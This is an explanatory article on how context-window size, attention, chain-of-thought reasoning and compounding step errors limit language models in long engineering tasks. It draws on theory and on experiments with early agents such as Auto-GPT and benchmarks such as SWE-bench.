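# Context length, attention and multi-step logic as limits on language models in engineering work

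## How a language model works through a long engineering task

A large language model is a program that takes a text and computes what is likely to come next. Engineers use these models to write and repair software. From the start, people have complained that the models lose track of long material and make logical errors, and that in a task with many steps a single error can spoil all the work that depends on it. Both complaints concern particular parts of the model and of the software around it.

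A hypothetical but ordinary database migration involves most of those parts. A company owns a program of 300,000 lines. The code that connects to the database (the database layer) depends on a library that nobody maintains any more, and an engineer asks a model to replace it. The change touches 40 files. The program has 2,000 automated tests, short routines that each check one piece of behaviour, and all of them have to keep passing. No single edit is very hard, but there are many of them, and a choice in one file limits the choices in the others.

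### Tokens and the context window

Language models process text as tokens. A tokenizer splits the text into pieces and replaces each piece with an integer. A token can be one character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts the average for English at about four characters, or three quarters of a word. The number of tokens depends on both the text and the model. In *CASHEWS* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious software packages, "Hello World" takes two tokens, while the shorter string `_0x50e6` takes six because random characters contain few patterns that the tokenizer can encode as a single token. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a million tokens as about 750,000 words on one model and about 555,000 on another.

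In *Correctness-Aware Repository Filtering Under Maximum Effective Context Window Constraints*, Mishra (2026) measured a quarter of a token per byte across 2,688 text files, so a 40-character line of code is about ten tokens. The start-up Magic also used ten tokens a line in *100M Token Context Windows*, equating 100 million tokens with about ten million lines. Google's *Long context* assumes 80-character lines, which gives twenty tokens a line. The program in the migration is three million tokens long at ten tokens a line, and would be six million at Google's rate.

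The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 passes. The model produces plans, explanations and code this way, and each token, right or wrong, becomes part of the input for the ones after it.

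Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that turn tokens into probabilities, and they do not change during the job. So after six hours on the migration, whatever the model has "learned" about this company's program has to be in the text it receives at that moment.

That text must fit within the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once, including its own output. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the window to a "working memory", as distinct from the model's training data. The user's request, the standing instructions, the descriptions of the available tools, every earlier message and every file the model has opened all count toward the limit. So does the intermediate reasoning (the chain of thought) that many models write before they answer, even when the user never sees it.

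Anthropic's current models have windows of a million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 1,050,000, of which at most 922,000 can be input and 128,000 output. The migration's program is about three times as long as either window. Models also do not always make full use of a text that fits. Anthropic warns developers of "context rot", a fall in accuracy as the input grows, so a model's effective context length (the longest input at which it still meets a stated accuracy on a stated task) can be shorter than its window.

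### Attention, and why long inputs are expensive

Attention is the operation by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. The standard form comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models since. Inside a transformer every token is a vector, a list of numbers. From each vector the model computes three more: a query, which represents what would be useful at this position; a key, which represents what the token has to offer to others; and a value, the content it passes on. Then

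$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are tables that hold the queries, keys and values, with one row per token. The product $QK^{\top}$ ($K^{\top}$ is $K$ with rows and columns swapped) contains a score for every query with every key, and the score is high where the two vectors point the same way. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, keeps the scores from growing just because the vectors have more entries. The softmax function turns a row of scores $s_1, s_2, \dots$ into positive weights that sum to one, where token $j$ has weight $e^{s_j}/\sum_l e^{s_l}$. Multiplying by $V$ then gives a weighted average of the values. In a model that writes text, a mask sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, so their weights are zero and each position uses only itself and earlier positions.

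The 2017 model stacked its attention steps in layers, and each step ran eight attention operations, called heads, in parallel. Different heads learn to pick out different relations.

Suppose the model is about to write a function call in the 31st file of the migration. The query at that position can match the key of the line that defined the function, 400,000 tokens back, in one step. In earlier recurrent networks, information had to pass through every position in between. Ordinary attention scores every earlier token because the relevant ones can't be identified in advance.

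In each head of each layer, the first token has one attention score, with itself, the second has two, and so on, so $n$ tokens have $n(n+1)/2$ scores. The 2,048-token window of OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 has about 2.1 million scores, and a million tokens have about 500 billion. Making the text 488 times longer therefore makes the number of scores about 238,000 times larger.

Longer inputs can also reduce quality, because the attention weights sum to one and every extra token takes a share. If one relevant token has a score of 10 and all others score 0, it receives about 91% of the weight among 2,048 tokens but only about 2% among a million. Its score would have to rise by a little over 6 to get back to 91%, which is plausible. The arithmetic alone therefore doesn't prove that long inputs must fail, but it does show that a model has to separate relevant from irrelevant tokens more sharply as the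 input grows. Vaswani and colleagues noted that averaging reduces resolution somewhat, and offered multiple heads as a remedy. Anthropic's 2025 essay *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes an "attention budget" that each new token draws down. It adds that models get less practice with distant connections because short texts are more common than long ones in the training data. The essay predicts a gradual decline rather than a sudden one.

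A model that writes one token at a time can reuse earlier results instead of redoing all 500 billion comparisons for each token. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't depend on later ones, so the server can store them in a key-value cache. For each new token, the model compares one new query with the stored keys, so the work per token grows in proportion to the length of the text.

The store takes a great deal of memory, though. Willison (2024) quoted Magic's estimate that for Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, the cache for 100 million tokens would fill the memory of 638 Nvidia H100 chips for a single user. At 80 gigabytes per chip, that is roughly half a megabyte for each token, whose text takes up about four bytes on disk.

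### The agent loop

A model by itself only produces text, so to carry out the migration it needs software that opens files, makes edits and runs tests. A model that runs in a loop with such tools is an agent, and the software around it is the harness. In *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, Bui (2026) describes a harness as running the tools, managing the context, enforcing safety rules and saving the session.

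Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the instructions, the list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool request, such as a command to list the files in a folder. After a tool request, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The loop repeats until the model returns a final message.

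In the migration, the agent might start by searching for every use of the old library. It opens one of the files, writes an edit and runs the tests, and eleven of them fail. The error messages go into the prompt, the model produces another edit, and the tests run again. Each round adds new material to the prompt, which still contains everything from earlier rounds.

Codex keeps nothing on the server between requests, so the harness sends the full history every time. If 300 tool calls add 3,000 tokens each, the history ends at 900,000 tokens, but the harness has sent about 135 million in total. Reusing the computation for the unchanged beginning of the prompt avoids most of the repeated work, and Bolin describes the computation needed to run the model as growing linearly instead of quadratically as a result. Reused tokens still take up as much space in the context window as any others.

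Source code may be the smaller part of what fills the context window. In *SwingArena* (2025), a benchmark built on real bug reports, 20 source files came to about 8,000 tokens on average for Go and about 54,000 for C++. Forty files would then take between 16,000 and 109,000 tokens, which fits easily into a current window. But if a full test run prints one line of ten tokens for each of the 2,000 tests, it adds 20,000 tokens, and 46 runs would use up GPT-6 Astra's entire input allowance. A sensible harness shortens this output, for example by keeping only the failures. Rereading files and the model's own reasoning use more tokens. Bui reports that sessions "routinely exceed" the token budget. When that happens, the harness has to drop material or replace the history with a shorter summary, a step called compaction.

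### Three kinds of failure

Suppose the migration's new database layer corrupts some records. The model could have produced the error in three quite different ways.

The fact the model needed may have been missing from its context window. Suppose a nightly billing script builds its database commands from fragments of text and never names the old library. The agent's search doesn't find the script, so none of it reaches the model. A fact can also be lost later, if the agent read the script on the first morning but a summary left that fact out.

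A model can fail to use a fact even when it is in the context window. For example, an agent opens a file early in a session and reads in a comment that all times in the database are in Greenwich time. Six hundred thousand tokens later, the comment is still in the window, but the model writes a query that treats the times as local.

In the remaining case, the model uses the fact but draws a wrong inference from it, or contradicts an earlier decision. For example, an agent might decide that a function in the new layer returns an empty value when a record is missing. It later rereads the function, describes it correctly, and then writes a caller that checks for an error message instead.

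When people talk about a model's "attention span", they loosely mean both facts missing from its context window and facts in the window that it fails to use, and they use "logical reasoning" when talking about wrong inferences. The technical term "attention" is narrower. It refers to an operation on text already in the window, so a script that never entered the window is not an attention failure.

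A missing fact, an unused fact and a faulty inference can look identical to the engineer, who sees only a failing test or a damaged record. The engineer can tell from the session log whether a fact was missing, but not whether the model used a fact that was present. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) notes that a copy of the text in the prompt "establishes exposure, not use". One check is to repeat the fact directly before the question. If the error disappears, the model probably had not used the fact, and if it persists, faulty inference is the more likely cause. The check is imperfect because repeating a fact also signals that it matters, and picking out the right fact is part of reasoning.

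A larger window or a better search tool can supply missing facts but may not fix other failures. Jarmak compared an agent that had ordinary file tools with one that reached the same code through a retrieval server, using 370 paired tasks on large codebases. With the server, the agent found at least one needed file in 56% of tasks, up from 33%. The average score for the finished work rose by only 0.035, with an interval of 0.013 to 0.058 that Jarmak considers too narrow because many of the tasks came from the same repositories. Much of the extra evidence the agent received did not lead to correct edits.

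## Writing out the steps: early experiments and what theory proves, from 2021

The language models of 2020 to 2022 drew wrong inferences even from inputs of a dozen tokens, too short for the cause to be a missing or overlooked fact. Long arithmetic was the standard example. GPT-3 struggled to add numbers of more than three digits when it had to write the sum straight away. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) attributed this partly to the fixed number of layers in a transformer. Before writing the first digit of its answer, the model does the same number of sequential steps for 2 + 2 as for two eight-digit numbers, so it can't work longer on the harder sum.

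### Scratchpads and chains of thought

Nye and colleagues trained models to write intermediate results as text before giving the answer, without changing the models' design. They called this text a scratchpad. For 29 + 57, the model writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and then the answer, 86. The carry is now a token in the context window, so the model can attend to it when adding the tens digits.

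Researchers trained models with up to a billion weights to add numbers of up to eight digits. Without a scratchpad for writing out intermediate steps, even the largest model failed to learn addition. With one, models above a certain size learned it, and larger ones did better on nine- and ten-digit numbers, which were longer than any in their training. On a harder task, evaluating polynomials, a model with 137 billion weights was given four examples in its prompt and got 8.8% right directly and 20.1% with a scratchpad. A smaller model that was fine-tuned (trained further on the task itself) got 31.8% right directly and 50.7% with a scratchpad.

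In the experiment closest to engineering, a model had to predict the output of a short Python program. Its scratchpad was a trace that listed each executed line and the value of every variable after it. Trained on only 374 programming problems, the model with a scratchpad solved 5.1% of the test problems, while a model that answered directly solved 10.3%. Training on far more traces raised the scratchpad model's score to 26.6%. Traces also used up context, even in this early experiment. The model had a window of 1,024 tokens and could write 512, so Nye and colleagues scored only the 212 of 500 test problems whose traces fitted.

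Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got a similar effect without further training. They put eight solved word problems into the prompt, each with its reasoning written out, and the model continued in the same style. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT-3 model and Google's largest PaLM model, which had 540 billion weights. Models with well under 100 billion weights wrote fluent steps that made no sense, and their scores did not improve.

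Wei and colleagues tested whether the steps themselves helped or just the extra tokens. When the model wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning, it did about as well as with no reasoning. Reasoning placed after the answer didn't help either. So the model was using the content of the steps, though it could still get them wrong. In 50 wrong answers from another Google model, 46% of the chains were nearly right apart from a slip such as a miscalculation or a missing step, and the other 54% had serious errors of understanding or coherence. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same gap in scratchpads, which preserve intermediate results but don't check that each one follows from the last.

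### Faith and Fate

A model that writes correct steps might be carrying out a procedure or recognising pieces of problems it has seen before. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tried to tell these apart in *Faith and Fate* by drawing each problem as a computation graph, in which every node is a value and arrows lead to it from the values it depends on. For 7 × 49, the graph starts from the digits 7, 4 and 9. One node holds 7 × 9 = 63, which gives a 3 to write and a 6 to carry. Another holds 7 × 4 + 6 = 34, and the last joins the 34 and the 3 into 343. The depth of a graph is the longest chain of dependent steps. Its average parallelism, the number of nodes divided by the depth, is a rough measure of how much the solver must keep track of at once.

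They used three tasks:

- multiplication of numbers with up to five digits;
- Einstein's puzzle, in which clues such as "the cat lover lives in the red house" determine who lives where and owns what;
- a dynamic programming problem, which means one solved by building on the answers to smaller versions of itself. Given a list of integers, the model has to pick the numbers with the largest sum without taking two neighbours. For 3, 2, 1, 5, 2 the answer is 3 and 5.

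Without examples, ChatGPT got 55% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right and GPT-4 got 59%. On all three tasks, accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero as the numbers, puzzles and lists grew. It also fell as average parallelism rose.

To test whether the models just needed more training, Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, 142,000 lists and 41,000 puzzles. It became almost perfect on the sizes in its training data and failed on larger ones. Fine-tuning on fully written-out solutions gave the same result. Because some networks start to generalise only late, they also kept training on multiplication long after the model had stopped improving, at a cost of $90,000, but it still didn't generalise. Training on every multiplication up to five digits by five, with the steps written out, would have cost about $700 million at OpenAI's prices.

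Even wrong answers were often partly right, and Dziri and colleagues could predict which parts. They used relative information gain, the share of the uncertainty about an output $Y$ that disappears once the input $X$ is known:

$$\text{RelativeIG}(Y,X)=\frac{H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The last digits of two numbers determine the last digit of their product, so the gain is 1. For the first digit of the product, the gain from knowing the first digits of the two numbers is about 0.79. No such shortcut exists for the middle digits. The models tended to get the first and last digits right even when the product as a whole was wrong.

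For the written-out solutions, each node could be checked separately and put into one of four categories, three of them errors:

| Category | Value at the node | How the model got there |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | right | this step and all earlier ones are right |
| Local error | wrong | inputs right, step wrong |
| Propagation error | usually wrong | step right, but an input was wrong |
| Restoration error | right | step wrong |

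Nearly all nodes in the first layers were fully correct, and the share dropped towards zero deeper in the graph. Propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones, as one would expect if single steps are mostly sound and a few early mistakes make the later steps wrong. Restoration errors are odder, because 82.3% of the fine-tuned model's correct solutions to four-digit by two-digit multiplications, a size it had not trained on, contained at least one error in the intermediate steps. The model seems to have produced some of the answers without deriving them.

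Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models matched familiar sub-patterns and didn't learn the general procedure. They found that the partial computations behind correct answers appeared more often in the training data than those behind wrong answers. This finding is a correlation, and OpenAI gave them no access to its models' internals. GPT-3's failure on larger problems is stronger evidence, but only for that model and this kind of training.

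They also offered a mathematical argument. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability $\epsilon$, and after an error the model returns to the correct value with probability at most $c$. Over many steps, the chance of a correct result then falls exponentially towards a limit no higher than $c/(c+\epsilon)$. With a 1% error rate and no recovery, 37% of runs are still correct after 100 steps and almost none after 1,000, but if $c$ is also 1%, the limit is 50%. The result therefore depends heavily on $c$ being small. That is reasonable for a multiplication done in one go, where a wrong intermediate number rarely leads to the right product, but a model that rereads its work or runs a test can recover far more often.

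### Why models fail to learn multiplication

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) examined the inner workings of small models that had and had not learned to multiply two four-digit numbers. A two-layer transformer with four attention heads per layer, trained only on questions and answers, got less than 1% right. A model with 12 layers and eight heads did no better.

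The same two-layer design reached 100% with a training method called implicit chain of thought. At first, the training examples include all the intermediate steps. At each epoch (a pass through the training data), the method removes more of this text, starting from the left, until only the question and answer remain. The finished model writes no steps, so any intermediate computation happens in its two layers.

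To see what it has to do there, number the digits of the two factors $a_0, a_1, \dots$ and $b_0, b_1, \dots$ from the right. Digit $k$ of the product, $c_k$, comes from

$$s_k=\sum_{i+j=k}a_i b_j,\qquad \hat c_k=s_k+r_{k-1},\qquad c_k=\hat c_k \bmod 10,\qquad r_k=\lfloor \hat c_k/10\rfloor$$

where $r_k$ is the carry (and $r_{-1}=0$). A middle digit depends on many pairs of digits, directly or through the carry. In the successful model, heads in the first layer each attended to one pair of digits and stored information about their product at an earlier position. The second layer then collected the stored products that it needed. Bai and colleagues could read the running value $\hat c_k$ out of this model's internal vectors with a simple linear formula, far more accurately than from the model that had failed.

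The failed model quickly learned the first two digits and the last, then the third, but it never learned the four in between. Its training had got stuck at a solution that didn't use the distant digits. When Bai and colleagues added a second training target, predicting the running value, the model learned to multiply perfectly without seeing written steps.

This changes the interpretation of *Faith and Fate*. A two-layer transformer can do four-digit multiplication in one pass, so the problem is that ordinary training doesn't produce a model that does it. In an appendix, Dziri and colleagues report training GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI design, from scratch on 90 million products of numbers with up to four digits. It still failed to multiply pairs of three-digit numbers, and the same training problem may explain why.

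*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication depends on distant digits only because the digits are written in a single row. When the digit products are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only neighbouring cells, and a model with 321 weights is enough. This may well be right about multiplication, but it helps less with language models, which receive nearly everything as a row of tokens.

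### What a single pass can compute

Failed experiments can't show that a task is impossible for a transformer, because better training might succeed. Theorists instead study what a transformer could compute with the best possible weights.

A transformer's layers run one after another, while the comparisons within each layer run in parallel. A longer input therefore adds parallel work but no layers.

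Complexity theory has a close match in TC0, a class of problems defined through circuits. A circuit is a network of simple gates, and its depth is the longest path from input to output. A problem is in TC0 if circuits of some constant depth can solve it at every input length, using a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with that length. The gates may have any number of inputs, and they include majority gates, which output 1 when more than half their inputs are 1. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, answering in one pass, can only solve problems in TC0. Their proof relies on no unproved conjecture, but it assumes that the number of bits in each of the model's internal numbers grows at most with the logarithm of the input length, which is a generous allowance for real models.

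TC0 contains addition, multiplication and sorting, so the theorem can't explain why models failed at arithmetic. Dziri and colleagues noted that all their tasks belong to a class that transformers can express.

Showing a real limit requires a problem outside TC0. The usual candidate comes from NC1, the class of problems solvable by circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. NC1 contains all of TC0, and most complexity theorists believe it is larger, but nobody has proved this. David Barrington showed in the 1980s that keeping track of five objects through a sequence of rearrangements is as hard as any problem in NC1. If the two classes differ, no transformer of fixed depth can track the objects in one pass for sequences of every length.

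Writing out steps lets a model do more computation in sequence because each new token takes another pass through all the layers. A model with 80 layers that writes 500 tokens can perform 40,000 layers of computation in sequence. Guhao Feng and colleagues proved in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) that a transformer of constant size can evaluate arithmetic expressions and solve systems of linear equations if it writes out the steps. They also proved that a model of fixed depth and any reasonable width can't do this without the steps, but this second proof, unlike the first, relies on the unproven assumption that the complexity classes TC0 and NC1 differ.

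*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024) shows how the problems a transformer can solve depend on the number of steps it writes. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the input length, a slightly idealised transformer can simulate any finite-state machine, a device that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads its input. Such a machine can track the order of five objects through a series of swaps, using 120 states. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. These results about what written steps make possible are unconditional, but the claim that a single pass couldn't do the same still assumes that the complexity classes differ, which hasn't been proved.

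Binghui Peng, Srini Narayanan and Christos Papadimitriou took another route in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024). They studied function composition, where the answer to one lookup is the question for the next. A prompt might list each employee's manager and each manager's office, and then ask for the office of one employee's manager. Consider a single attention layer with $H$ heads, vectors of $d$ numbers and $p$ bits per number. If

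$$H(d+1)p<n\log_2 n$$

for $n$ names, the layer gives a wrong answer on some prompts, because too little information can reach the position where it writes the answer. This proof is unconditional, but it covers one layer only. With two, the first can find the manager and the second the office. For models with many layers, Peng and colleagues' limits concern harder logical problems and again depend on an unproved conjecture.

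### Five objects and eight swaps

Take five objects in the order A B C D E, and swap the contents of two neighbouring positions eight times. With each state written down, the work looks like this:

| Step | Positions swapped | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 3 | 4 and 5 | B C A E D |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | C B A E D |
| 5 | 3 and 4 | C B E A D |
| 6 | 2 and 3 | C E B A D |
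| 7 | 4 and 5 | C E B D A |
| 8 | 1 and 2 | E C B D A |

To write each line, the model needs only the line above and one swap. A thousand swaps would take a thousand lines, but no line would be harder than the first. The model still has to find the latest state among many similar ones and copy it correctly every time.

A model that must answer in one pass can't work down the table, since a long enough list has more swaps than the model has layers. It can use fewer layers by combining swaps in pairs. One round turns the eight swaps into four rearrangements, a second turns those into two, and a third into one. After two rounds, the first four swaps have become "take the objects from positions 3, 2, 1, 5, 4" and the last four "take them from 4, 1, 2, 5, 3". Applying the first rearrangement and then the second to A B C D E gives E C B D A again.

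This takes three rounds for eight swaps, ten for about a thousand and twenty for about a million. Because the number of rounds keeps growing, a long enough list will need more than any fixed number of layers can do, unless there is a better method that nobody has found. Still, if a model could do one round in every few layers, 80 layers would be enough for very long lists. But training may not find this method, as multiplication shows.

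With four objects or fewer, a constant number of rounds is enough for any number of swaps, because the possible rearrangements have a simpler structure. The conjectured limit first appears with five objects.

### What the theorems leave open for engineering

The theorems about a single pass concern the worst case over inputs of unlimited length. They prove that, if the conjecture holds, a model must fail on some input, but they don't establish at what length this happens or how common such inputs are. An engineer's inputs are finite and mostly not designed to be hard.

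They also apply to a model that answers at once, without writing out any steps. The agent in the database migration writes tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, and it can run the program when it needs to know what a variable contains after 50 statements. Most of its work is also unlike tracking swaps. For example, choosing a sensible interface for the new database layer doesn't depend on maintaining a single correct state that one mistake would make wrong.

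The encouraging theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them or that a real model will carry out each step reliably. They also allow a polynomial number of steps, which can be far more than a million-token window holds. For engineering work, the important quantity is therefore the error rate per written step, which has to be measured.

### A claimed horizon of 20 to 30 steps

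Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tried to connect theory and measurement. They claim that transformers are limited on tasks that require keeping one exact state through every step, and that accuracy falls below 50% somewhere between 19 and 31 steps. They make the claim most strongly on their conference poster: "Past ∼20 exact reasoning steps, attention can no longer track state".

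Their main test gave twelve models a row of 8, 12 or 16 elements to bring into a target order by swapping neighbours, with the state written after each swap. The depth of a puzzle is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. In a second condition, the models could call a program that returns the solution. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, scored as follows:

| Depth of puzzle | Writing out the steps | With the solver |
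|---|---|---|
| 10 or less | 87.5% | 94.2% |
| 11–20 | 64.5% | 93.8% |
| 21–30 | 43.0% | 92.1% |
| 31–40 | 25.8% | 89.4% |
| 41–50 | 13.9% | 86.7% |
| over 50 | 6.6% | 82.3% |

The decline is steep but smooth, with no sudden change at step 20. In one failed solution, for example, the model chose to swap the second and third numbers in the row 1, 3, 4, 2, 5. It wrote 1, 4, 2, 3, 5 instead of 1, 4, 3, 2, 5, even though the correct starting row was in its context window, one line above.

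The theorem behind the horizon starts from an assumption about errors. Guo and colleagues assume that the chance of a mistake at step $i$, given that everything before it was right, is $\epsilon_0+gi$, so that it grows steadily along the chain. The chance of no mistake in $m$ steps is the product of all the $1-\epsilon_0-gi$. Since $1-x\le e^{-x}$, it follows that

$$P(\text{no error in }m\text{ steps})\le\exp\left(-m\epsilon_0-\frac{g\,m(m+1)}{2}\right)$$

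The proof is correct and short, but its result depends on the assumption and on the two numbers, which the paper fitted to the same accuracy curve that the formula then describes. For GPT-4o the fit gave $\epsilon_0=0.02$ and $g=0.001$, and the bound reaches 50% at about 22 steps. If errors didn't grow ($g=0$), the 2% error rate alone would put the halfway point at 35 steps. If both numbers were ten times smaller, it would be at about 99. So the theorem doesn't fix the horizon at 20 or 30 steps for transformers in general, and a model that makes fewer mistakes has a longer one.

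Guo and colleagues also derive, under further assumptions, a limit on how much information one attention layer can read. With rough figures for GPT-4o, the limit is about 18,400 bits, while specifying the order of 16 elements takes 44 bits. They acknowledge that this limit isn't what stops the models, and they leave a rigorous link between it and the growing error rate as an open problem. They found that attention spread over more tokens as the chain grew, but they estimate that this accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors. They didn't measure the cause they propose for the rest.

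Their other main argument for an architectural ceiling is that training didn't help. They fine-tuned one model with 8 billion weights on 5,000 solved puzzles, and it gained 0.9 percentage points on puzzles deeper than 20. This is weak evidence, because Bai and colleagues' two-layer model scored under 1% with ordinary training but 100% with a different method.

The poster also attributes the failures to the long reasoning itself. The experiment can't show this, because the puzzles that need more steps are also harder. When the prompt encouraged longer reasoning on the same puzzles, accuracy rose by 0.6 to 1.2 points.

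One result bears directly on the difference between context and reasoning. When Guo and colleagues cut the context window of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B from 128,000 tokens to 8,000, its horizon fell only from 28 to 27, so a larger window would not have helped it with these puzzles.

The horizon also varies between models, and was 19 or 20 for the two smallest and 31 for o3-mini, a small OpenAI model trained to reason at length. Guo and colleagues ran reasoning models at medium or default effort and describe the horizons they measured for them as lower bounds. They also capped the visible output at 8,192 tokens, which may have cut off some of the longest solutions. In other tests, models have carried out hundreds or thousands of simple steps correctly, so there is no general ceiling near 30. Those tasks were easier because the model was given the updates to carry out and didn't have to find the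 moves itself, so the results don't contradict the scores on these puzzles.

Two other papers from 2026 reach similar conclusions. One, also titled *The Deterministic Horizon* but subtitled *Impossibility Results as Design Specifications for Trustworthy AI Systems*, places the horizon where the error rate of a single step reaches one half, again under stated assumptions about how errors grow. The other, *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, derives a collapse from noise that accumulates as the model writes, even when there is only one path to follow. Both results depend on assumptions about how errors build up, which experiments would have to confirm.

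The practical advice in Guo and colleagues' paper holds up better than the theory. On 500 bug-finding tasks that they chose because each required tracking variables' values across files, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 29.6% by written reasoning and 91.2% with a tool. They note that the gain from an exact solver is the most that a tool could add. Still, where a program can compute the state exactly, it makes little sense to have the model work it out in writing.

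## The first agents and the argument from compounding errors, 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Within weeks, programmers were running it in loops with tools, so that one job could take dozens of steps with nobody checking them. The early results were poor, and a short formula about compounding errors seemed to explain why.

### Auto-GPT and its loops

The best known of these agents was Auto-GPT, by the game designer Toran Bruce Richards. Its project page, Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, advertised a program that would "autonomously achieve whatever goal you set". As Zvi Mowshowitz explained in *On AutoGPT* (2023), GPT-4 wrote a list of tasks, put them in order and carried them out, while the surrounding software kept notes outside the context window.

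*Auto-GPT Unmasked* (Xiao, 2023) calculated that April that a step filling GPT-4's window of 8,000 tokens cost about 29 cents, and that a small task often took 50 steps, or $14.40. Many users never got a result, and some reported loops that ran all night. *Auto-GPT*, a post on the blog Thought Eddies, describes asking the agent to find a simple, healthy recipe and save it to a file. The agent opened a recipe website, failed to extract a recipe, and then searched the same site several more times. Mowshowitz found that the program also got distracted and left work half-finished, but he expected quick improvement because nobody had yet tried the obvious fixes.

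People disagreed about the cause. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, pointed to the finite context window, because an agent may well repeat earlier attempts that are no longer in its context. Xiao blamed the small set of available commands and GPT-4's weakness at breaking a problem into parts.

GPT-4 also repeated itself in conversations far too short to fill the context window. In *GPT-4 Doesn't Figure Things Out, It Already Knows Them* (2023), Steve Newman described giving it a changed version of the puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. The cabbage couldn't be left with either animal, so it had to cross first. GPT-4 took the goat first, as in the classic puzzle, apologised when corrected, and took the goat again. It also wrote that nothing prevented leaving the wolf with the cabbage, just after restating the rule against it. It solved the puzzle at once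 when Newman replaced the animals and the cabbage with made-up words. The rule was already in the window, so a larger window would not have helped.

### Two systematic tests

In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) gave 12 tasks to four agents, three built on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude. The tasks ranged from finding a password on a computer to retraining a language model. The agents succeeded in nine of 48 runs, all on the same four simple tasks. One agent ended more than half of its unfinished tasks in a repetitive loop. In other runs, agents gave up after a setback, or concluded that a password was invalid when the fault was in their own code.

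Some of these failures came from missing facts. One agent had to research a student and passed the search to a second copy of the model, but its request left out the student's university. The copy researched someone else with the same name, and the agent used that research in its next step.

Kinniment and colleagues doubted that loops would disappear predictably as models grew, though they thought fine-tuning, a different harness or more randomness in choosing tokens might help. They had turned this randomness off, which makes it harder for a model to leave a loop by chance. The release version of GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than an early version, but it had both more fine-tuning and a much larger context window, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

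*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 models in eight environments, including a command line, a database and an online shop. Models most often failed to finish a task because they used up their turns or kept repeating themselves. This happened in 24% of command-line tasks and 68% of those that involved searching a large collection of linked facts. Overflowing the context window ended at most 3.5% of tasks in any environment. Limited context could still have caused some of the repetition, though. The harness cut the history to about 3,500 tokens by dropping the oldest messages, so a model could repeat an action because it no longer had the record of its first attempt.

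### SWE-bench

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects on GitHub. The projects averaged 438,000 lines, but the average human fix changed only 33. A model received the report and some of the project's files, and had to write the whole fix in one attempt without running any code. The fix counted only if the project's tests passed.

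Claude 2 did best, with 1.96%, or 45 problems. A keyword search chose the files, and Jimenez and colleagues varied how many tokens of code it could supply:

| Limit on supplied code (tokens) | Share of the needed files included | Problems solved by Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 29.6% | 1.96% |
| 27,000 | 44.4% | 1.87% |
| 50,000 | 51.1% | 1.22% |

At the highest limit the model received more of the code it needed, but solved only 28 problems. Jimenez and colleagues concluded that the models had trouble finding the faulty lines among so much other code.

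Length explains only a small part of the failure, though. Claude 2 solved 4.8% of problems when it received exactly the files that the human fix had changed, and 5.9% when the researchers cut those files down to the changed lines and 15 lines on either side. The shorter input showed where to make the change, but the model still failed on 94% of problems. Some of those problems may have depended on code elsewhere, and in almost a third of cases the edit was too badly formed for the software to apply.

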